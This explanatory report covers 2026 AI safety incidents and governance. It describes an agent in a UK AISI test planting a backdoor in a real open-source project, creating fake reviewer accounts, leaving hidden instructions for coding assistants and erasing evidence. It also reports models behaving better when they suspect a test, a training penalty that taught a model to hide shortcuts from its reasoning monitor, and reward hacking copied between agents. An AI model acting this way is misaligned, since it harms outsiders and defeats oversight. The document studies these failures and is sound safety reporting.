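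If the lawyers are right, the Act is weakest at the stage where OpenAI ran its models without their usual safeguards. Other laws would still apply to a break-in at another company. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew OpenAI's agents were responsible. Schneier asks why the United States has not charged OpenAI under its main anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One obstacle is that the law generally requires intentional access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems.

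## The UK test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a software project

In the same month as the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project during a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that examines frontier models for dangerous abilities, and is the kind of third-party evaluator Hassabis wants more of. It had deliberately given its agents internet access, whereas OpenAI's agents had to find a way online.

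### Thirty-four hours in July

UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from one of the ranges. The institute's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity organisations. The institute gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

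One Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a public software project whose name happened to match a word from the exercise's theme, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). That led it to a second developer, whose email domain matched a record on the agent's own machine. Neither developer had any connection to AISI, but the agent planned to corrupt software that one of them maintained, wait for an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network, and take over a machine there.

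Without being told to deceive anyone, Claude Mythos 5 submitted a change to the project that hid malicious code behind a working bug fix. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve the change. One account posted that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another thanked it for the independent check. The agent also sent the developers files and messages under invented names, and left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

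A bystander read the code and warned publicly that it was malicious. The agent denied this, erased the evidence from the record of its changes and went through three versions of the hidden code. The maintainer refused the change and closed the request.

AISI learned of the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The bystander almost certainly caught the agent before AISI did, because the agent had already answered its critics several times.

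The maintainer was fully a human in the loop, since the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval. But the maintainer had not agreed to be AISI's last safeguard. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosts the project, notified the people involved only afterwards. The maintainer did better than many of the doctors in the trials of automation bias, perhaps because code from a stranger invites more suspicion than advice from a trusted tool. The public warning must also have helped. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

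In all, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of this one agent's campaign. AISI found no resulting harm.

### Replaying the attack

The record is mixed on whether the agent thought the developers were part of the exercise, which could excuse its behaviour. It called them "personas" in its reasoning. But according to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent at first ruled out one method because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later wrote that it was working on the real GitHub and that "the consequences are genuine", but it carried on.

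UK AISI tested the excuse by replaying the attack. It published its main findings on 23 October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full results are in a technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

When the record of an agent's work becomes too long for the model to read at once, software replaces it with a summary, and the model continues from there. For the replays, the researchers produced such a summary for the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. In some replays, the model continued the task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access supplied the replies from websites and tools. In others, the researchers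 stopped the task and asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions.

The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 samples. This explicit order worked far better than the facts that should have made it unnecessary. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 31%. The order appeared in the summary, but a developer would usually put it in the main instructions, where it might have worked better. AISI had not told the original agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed the instruction. Adding it would be easy, but the three attacks suggest it would not always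 be enough.

In Anthropic's own replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In AISI's replays, however, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The size of this mismatch depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

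### Reasoning towards permission

Järviniemi and colleagues attribute the behaviour to "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it finish the task instead of weighing the evidence. They listed 15 types of argument that they judged clearly invalid, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, Mythos 5 took the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file.

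All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The maintainer was real, so researchers could more easily overlook bad arguments for that conclusion. An agent in a simulated network also has some reason to expect simulated people. The replays are better evidence, because the attacks continued even when the model's answers showed that it could draw the right conclusion.

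Only 11–57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

An agent's excuses can mislead a monitor that reads its reasoning. Anthropic said that its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But after a separate incident with the same model, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. These statements can both be true, since they concern different incidents and possibly different monitors. AISI's alert in July came from network traffic, which looks the same whatever the agent writes about its motives.

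Even so, the agent's reasoning could have served as a warning. Obsolete reports that a second AI, assigned to summarise the agent's thoughts, apparently refused at one point because they described deceiving maintainers and evading detection. AISI had no system for monitoring the run in real time, so the refusal did not stop the agent.

### Newer models and recognised tests

To find out how common the behaviour was, AISI wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and tested eight models on them. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts, as in July. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its written reasoning when it did not.

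| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
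| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's zero is much less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. A model that holds back because it cannot open an email account may attack once it becomes more capable or the account becomes easier to open.

The later Claude models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were much more suspicious that the exercise was an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well when it suspects such a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

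Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model attacks in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it suspects an alignment test. If it is suspicious in 2% of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of about 59%. If its successor has the same tendencies but is suspicious in 95% of runs, they will measure 3%. The measured rate has fallen by a factor of 20, but the successor is no safer in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test. Nobody knows how much of the real fall was caused by increased suspicion.

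Testers could limit their analysis to runs in which the model wrote nothing about a test, but a model may not write down every suspicion. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it said it was an alignment test 45% of the time, though the question may have suggested some of those answers.

A different suspicion, that the websites and tools are fake, can raise the measured rate, because a model that believes this may attack more freely than it would in reality. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. It was right about the results, and an attack on an imaginary developer hurts nobody. The researchers still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 also wrote that its targets were simulated when they were real people. GPT-6 Astra's attacks also went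 beyond its assigned task, whether or not the target existed.

Anthropic found a smaller improvement in its own tests. The share of simulated runs with severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. In AISI's exercises, the corresponding fall was from 60% to 0.3%. The tests differed, so neither result refutes the other, but the size of the improvement remains very uncertain.

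### Where AISI and Anthropic disagree

The two organisations worked separately but shared transcripts and discussed their findings, and they agree on most of what happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the open internet access was deliberate and that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope in nine runs. Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that its reasoning was biased towards treating real targets as simulated.

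XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and AISI disagree on why newer models behave better. The possible reasons are improved training and greater awareness of being tested, and AISI thinks it cannot separate the two. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows what it changed in training, but it also sells the newer models. The published results support AISI's caution. METR's independent review of the transcripts may narrow the disagreement.

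AISI also has only a tentative explanation for the original behaviour. It suspects that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and that its safety training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work. AISI also contributed to the behaviour in a number of runs by misconfiguring the instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed.

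### An accident caused by a safety test

As with an oil spill, the attack put outsiders at risk who had no say in the operation. If the maintainer had approved the code, it would have compromised anyone working on the project and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the program. The maintainer could then have withdrawn the release, but not cleaned the computers that had already installed it. The maintainer prevented all of this by refusing one request, which supports Hassabis's emphasis on stopping harm before it spreads. Unlike the people along the Gulf coast, however, the outsiders here were able to stop the accident themselves.

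The case also complicates Hassabis's call for more third-party evaluators. Evaluators may have to remove a model's safeguards and give it realistic tools to find out the worst it can do, so each new evaluator is another place where an accident can start. Obsolete asks why AISI was still running such a test without better monitoring and internet controls four days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. AISI accepts that it should have reconsidered open internet access sooner.

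UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and redesigned its tests, and could resume most of them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

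Full simulation is safer still, but the results are harder to trust if models recognise the simulation, as GPT-6 Astra usually did. Evaluators therefore have to give up some realism for containment, at least until their simulations improve. They also depend on developers for access. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after the summer's incidents, and eWeek reports that the company kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK's pre-release testing.

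## Gemini 4 Argon: what monitoring caught and what it missed

AISI had no system for watching Mythos 5 as it worked, but Google has one for Gemini 4 Argon. According to the blogger thezvi's review of the Argon safety report, software tracks the model's actions, reads its written reasoning, and can call in a dedicated response team. Google considers reading the reasoning one of its most effective techniques, but one of its own training runs shows how a developer can undermine that technique by mistake.

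### Actions, outputs and written reasoning

An agent's actions are the commands it runs, the files it changes and the websites it contacts. A log of them shows what happened but often not why, since an engineer and a thief may copy the same file. Outputs are the finished work, such as a message or a program. A monitor can find faults in them only if it can tell good work from bad. Written reasoning is the text a model produces on the way to an answer or action, and it can reveal a purpose before anything happens.

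Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, had Argon run a simulated vending-machine business and scored it on the money in its virtual bank account at the end. The Russian site iXBT reported in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026) that Argon lied to suppliers and refused refunds for faulty goods. A log of its actions would show only that a customer never got a refund, which could be an oversight. Its reasoning showed that it had decided to ignore the customer because paying would lower its score.

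In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, to look for reward hacking in a frontier model's written reasoning during training. GPT-4o was very effective at this, and the frontier model's reasoning often included an explicit plan to subvert the task. The researchers left open whether written reasoning includes everything that influences a model's behaviour.

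Google's plan for controlling its own agents treats them like employees with office keys who might work against the company. Staff can review low-risk, reversible actions afterwards from the logs, but software has to block the most dangerous ones before they take effect, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind treats its own AI agents like rogue employees*. Google DeepMind (2026) judges the system by coverage (the fraction of activity monitored), recall (the fraction of misbehaviour caught) and time to response.

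Recall is the hardest of these to measure in real use, because nobody has a list of what the monitor missed. Anthropic disclosed in September that an early version of Claude had broken into outside systems during tests in January. It discovered this only in August, despite an earlier review, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. Any estimate of Anthropic's recall made before August would have been too high.

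### A penalty in the wrong place

On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and it did the latter. According to a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and contributed to no production model. It is evidence about a way of training models, and only indirectly about Argon.

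The best-known figure from the run is a 61% fall in the frequency of words connected with cheating between the start and end of training. It does not measure how often the model took shortcuts, and features of the model's solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common over the same period. Of all the reward hacks Google identified at each stage, the share that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

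Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and that the number then rose by 26% to 1,260, in line with the signs in its solutions. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, from 112 to 459. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to 801, or about 10%, far less than 61%. One possible explanation for the gap is that the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer or milder words for them.

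The penalty weakened the monitor but did not disable it. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. Someone who read the reasoning closely could still have found nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one pair of runs.

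Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors and urges other companies to do the same. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a tentative consensus in the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving. Kavukcuoglu's promise to keep human oversight depends partly on people being able to read the models' reasoning.

This policy may not be enough. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites research in which models learned to hide reward hacking in their reasoning when training had penalised only their final actions. The concealment carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Every developer penalises some bad actions, so a company can weaken its monitor even if it never penalises the reasoning itself. In thezvi's view, Google's precautions seem to have limited the damage so far, but monitoring is getting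 harder for other reasons.

### Would Argon sabotage its monitors?

Google also tested whether Argon would interfere with safety monitoring when it had the chance. Dragan and Popa report that it did not, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* explains how Google built such tests for earlier Gemini models. The model does a coding task in one of Google's own safety research projects, and the task itself gives it a chance to weaken a safeguard, such as the monitor that reads its reasoning. The researchers add no artificial flaws to the code. A model that was only doing the task would have no reason to tamper with the safeguard, so tampering is strong evidence of a problem.

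Argon showed much more awareness of being tested than earlier Gemini models, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence, as with the later Claude models. In one piece of reasoning that thezvi quotes, it rejected a form of sabotage because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but the reason would not apply if the model thought nobody would find out. Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour worse. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* points to cases where a model thought the exercise was testing its skill at deception and tried to do well.

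Google also could not attribute the result to a lack of ability, because it could not rule out that Argon, without extra safeguards, was approaching the level at which a model might undermine or evade human oversight. According to thezvi, Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it then performs worse on hard tasks. This offers some protection, because the most dangerous tasks also tend to be hard. Developers may also learn about such abilities late. Cheng notes that nobody knew when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released that it was unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, because the benchmark for this did not yet exist.

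A model can pass every test and still misbehave occasionally, even if it never recognises that it is being tested. If it behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time, which could still mean up to 3,000 bad runs in a million. Testers would need roughly 300,000 clean results to show with the same confidence that there were fewer than ten.

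A model can also leave monitors alone and misbehave in other ways. In October the testing firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and about 40 of them began probing the live website of the research group Epoch AI. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory Labs identified the model as Argon and that Epoch has not verified this. Epoch's staff noticed the traffic themselves, as Hugging Face's staff had in July.

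### Cheating that spreads between agents

Google's tests, as described for earlier models, examine one model at a time, but companies increasingly run agents in teams. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and encourages them to pursue goals together, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, studied whether agents in such teams pick up cheating from one another.

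The study consists of 17 experiments, each with its design and predictions fixed beforehand. It covers 20,111 agents from six frontier models. An agent is one working session and is counted again in each new round. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents had instructions not to write special code to get around the test, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In many experiments, agents could also open a file containing their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted each piece.

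| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheating neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% |
| No cheating neighbour in such a network | 2% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The best causal evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the label. When Vaid added to the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, but the cheat also gave them working code, which would explain why so many copied it after a rejection.

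The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, so its recall was over 99%. But the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw it cheated. The reviewer and the agents all ran on gpt-5.6-luna, which could evidently recognise a cheat in another agent's work and still produce one.

A monitor that checks each agent separately could probably have caught those 59 as well, but it would have raised 59 alarms without showing that they had a common source. To stop the spread, somebody has to watch what passes between agents and remove or correct it. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat works. In the large networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Once the system had accepted the cheat, though, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

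The results also cast doubt on safety tests of single agents. A tester who saw gpt-5.6-luna cheat 7% of the time when working alone would badly underestimate how often it cheats in a team that has already accepted a cheat. In July, OpenAI's agents had shown something similar outside the laboratory when they passed tools and passwords to one another.

It is uncertain how far this applies to other models and other work. About 80% of the agents ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's, so the ranking may depend on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass honestly.

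The habit of cheating also carried over weakly. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem.

### Nine real alarms among a thousand

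Cheating was common in Vaid's experiments, so most of the submissions that an automatic detector flagged were cheats. In ordinary use, serious misbehaviour is presumably much rarer, so even an accurate monitor will produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a company runs its agents a million times and ten of the runs are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If $n$ is the number of runs, $h$ the number of harmful ones, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is:

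$$\frac{rh}{rh+f(n-h)} = \frac{9}{9+1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

Investigators would see about 111 false alarms for every real one, and one harmful run would raise no alarm at all. A better monitor would help them mainly by making fewer false accusations:

| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

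Raising recall to 100% at the original false-alarm rate would add one real alarm and leave the 1,000 false ones. That may still be worth a lot of money if the tenth run does serious damage. A company can cut false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but it will miss more real cases. Google's three measures don't include the false-alarm rate, so a company could improve its coverage and recall while sending its response team more false alarms than it can handle.

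If each alarm takes two hours to investigate, 1,009 of them take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. A company with a million runs a day would need about 250 people on duty every day, and they would have to stay alert through a hundred or more false alarms for each real one. OpenAI's staff dismissed a correct alert in June. Even a fast halt system is little use if investigators have come to expect every alarm to be false.

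Real alarms also vary in seriousness. The Decoder reports that when Google analysed a million coding tasks by its own agents, most of the problems it flagged came from overzealousness rather than malice. Someone still had to investigate the flagged problems to tell the two apart.

Hassabis's call for more spending on monitoring therefore has to cover investigators as well as software. Few cost figures are available. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst put the cost of training a model comparable to Argon at up to $400 million, according to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*. In OpenAI's expanded system, monitoring adds 20% to computing power. If it added the same percentage to the whole training cost, it would cost up to $80 million, not counting pay for the people who read the alarms. This estimate is rough because it applies one company's ratio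 to an outsider's estimate for another, and agents also need monitoring after training.

In the autumn, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes stronger internal monitoring, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Outsiders could judge that promise much better if the companies published how many alarms they receive, how many they investigate and how long the investigations take.

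Companies will probably use AI for much of the investigation. METR's three-person team did so when it examined the Hugging Face attack, because reading the records by hand would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have detected any.

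## Hassabis's plan for a frontier AI standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026, Hassabis called on the United States to set up a standards body to test frontier models before release. His podcast advice, given four months later, leaves each company to decide how much it spends on monitoring. The standards body might eventually take part of that decision away from companies.

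Hassabis would model the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it.

### How the body would work

The body would first choose a set of benchmarks to decide which models to test. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published the weights. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Hassabis names no benchmarks or scores, and he expects the thresholds to change as models improve.

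Developers would at first submit frontier models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Some coverage reported this maximum as a minimum. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. The essay sets no date for this change and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests were good enough.

The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk areas, and the body would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. It would test agents for deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. It would also check that models produce reasoning that people can read. Google's accidental penalty had made such reasoning less reliable in one of its models.

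Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every three months at first. The companies would help design them, but the body should later write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train a model to pass. A model could still recognise that it was being tested, as Argon and the later Claude models often did.

The essay's most far-reaching proposal, which takes up half a sentence, is that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the frontier laboratories if the situation became serious enough. Hassabis doesn't say what would trigger a slowdown or whether a company could refuse. Federal backing would matter because competitors who agree among themselves to delay their products risk an antitrust case.

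Industry would provide most of the money, since testing takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should make up most of the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

### Who supported it

The proposal won quick support from Hassabis's rivals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called it "an important piece", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. OpenAI's Sam Altman described it as "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government control.

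None of these remarks committed anyone to submit a model, and the companies also had a commercial reason to want a predictable procedure. In June, an export-control order had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6's launch to partners the government had vetted.

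Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger regulator. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration, the government agency that regulates flying. Amodei's regulator could block releases from the day it began work, whereas Hassabis's body would have to earn that power.

### Whether the body exists

Hassabis wanted the body running "before year-end". The companies had not announced a launch by 5 December 2026, and the version they are planning lacks the federal oversight he proposed.

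The government considered his idea. Bloomberg reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing an independent regulator for AI models (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, Claims Journal, 2026). According to 杨, in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft the proposal, which would have made the new body answer to the SEC, a securities regulator. Kahn explains this odd choice by noting that no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation.

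The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

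Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that its enforcement powers remain undefined. The working group had also not decided whether the body should test models itself or leave that to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing. These details come from unnamed people, and the plan may have changed since September.

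The White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it has no legal force, no penalties and no federal agency to supervise it. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test.

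In June, the president had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release, so the accord moved responsibility back to the companies, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes. Bessent also shifted toward company responsibility. He had helped draft plans for a regulator in July, but in October he said that "the people at the labs" had to accept responsibility, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. The task force has until around the start of February 2027 to report on AI's risks and the government's role.

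On 3 December, the companies that signed the AI accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If they meet those deadlines, the auditors may start work before the body that is supposed to certify them exists.

### Why good intentions may not be enough

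A simple game shows why two companies could both agree with Hassabis about monitoring and still neglect it. Two labs each decide whether to pay for thorough monitoring or skimp on it. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for that lab. Lab A's result comes first in each pair.

| | Lab B monitors | Lab B skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A monitors | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A skimps | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

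If B monitors, A gets 3 by monitoring and 4 by skimping, because it can use the money and computing time it saves to get ahead. If B skimps, A gets 1 by monitoring and 2 by skimping. A therefore does better by skimping whatever B does, and so does B. Both skimp and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had monitored, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

A shared rule can change the choice. Suppose an inspector catches a laboratory that skimps with probability $q$ and imposes a penalty $F$. Skimping is then worth $4-qF$ if the rival monitors and $2-qF$ if the rival skimps, so monitoring is the better choice in both cases when:

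$$qF > 1$$

If the inspector catches half of all skimping, the penalty must be greater than 2 to deter it. With a penalty of 3, a laboratory that skimps gets an average of 2.5 if its rival monitors and 0.5 if its rival skimps, while a laboratory that monitors gets 3 and 1. Both laboratories therefore monitor, neither is penalized, and each gets 3 instead of 2. This is why companies can sincerely ask for a rule that would punish them for skimping.

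The rule has to cover both A and B. If it forces only A to monitor, B skimps and A gets 1, less than it had without any rule. Amodei made a similar argument in an essay published on 30 November. He wrote that only a law could secure general compliance, because a single company can break a voluntary arrangement, according to Portfolio's *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026). The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for common standards so that careful laboratories would not fall behind.

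Laboratories might also manage without a regulator, because they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each one monitors until it sees the other skimp, and then skimps for good. A laboratory that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every time. If it values each round at $\delta$ times the one before, keeping its word pays when:

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 4+\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

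A company that expects to compete for decades would easily meet this condition. One that believes the first laboratory to build superintelligence will win permanently may not, because it gives later rounds little weight. The arrangement also fails if the companies can't see whether their rivals are skimping. Auditors who publish their findings could help with that, even without the power to punish.

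Some people would reply that AI companies need no rule because accidents are expensive enough to deter skimping. Suppose that, in the game, skimping raises the chance of a serious incident by three percentage points and the incident costs 100. The expected cost is 3, far more than the 1 a laboratory gains by skimping. OpenAI paused its largest training run and paid for much more monitoring after the Hugging Face intrusion, which offers some support for this view. Customers may also pay more for agents they can trust, which would make monitoring profitable in itself.

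But OpenAI made those changes after the accident, and a company considers only the damage it expects to pay for. If outsiders bear 80 of the 100, skimping costs the laboratory an expected 0.6, and it still comes out ahead although the total expected harm is 3. Liability laws such as the Oil Pollution Act reduce this gap by making the company pay for more of the damage, but they don't guarantee good preparation. BP still drilled Macondo without a capping stack ready. Self-interest probably does lead companies to do a good deal of monitoring for frequent, visible failures, but it protects much less against a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

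### Who would write the rules

Critics fear two opposite kinds of industry capture. One is that the large companies would use the body to hold back competitors. In September, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Gomez runs a competitor, but 李 reports similar worries from others in the industry, especially about developers of open models.

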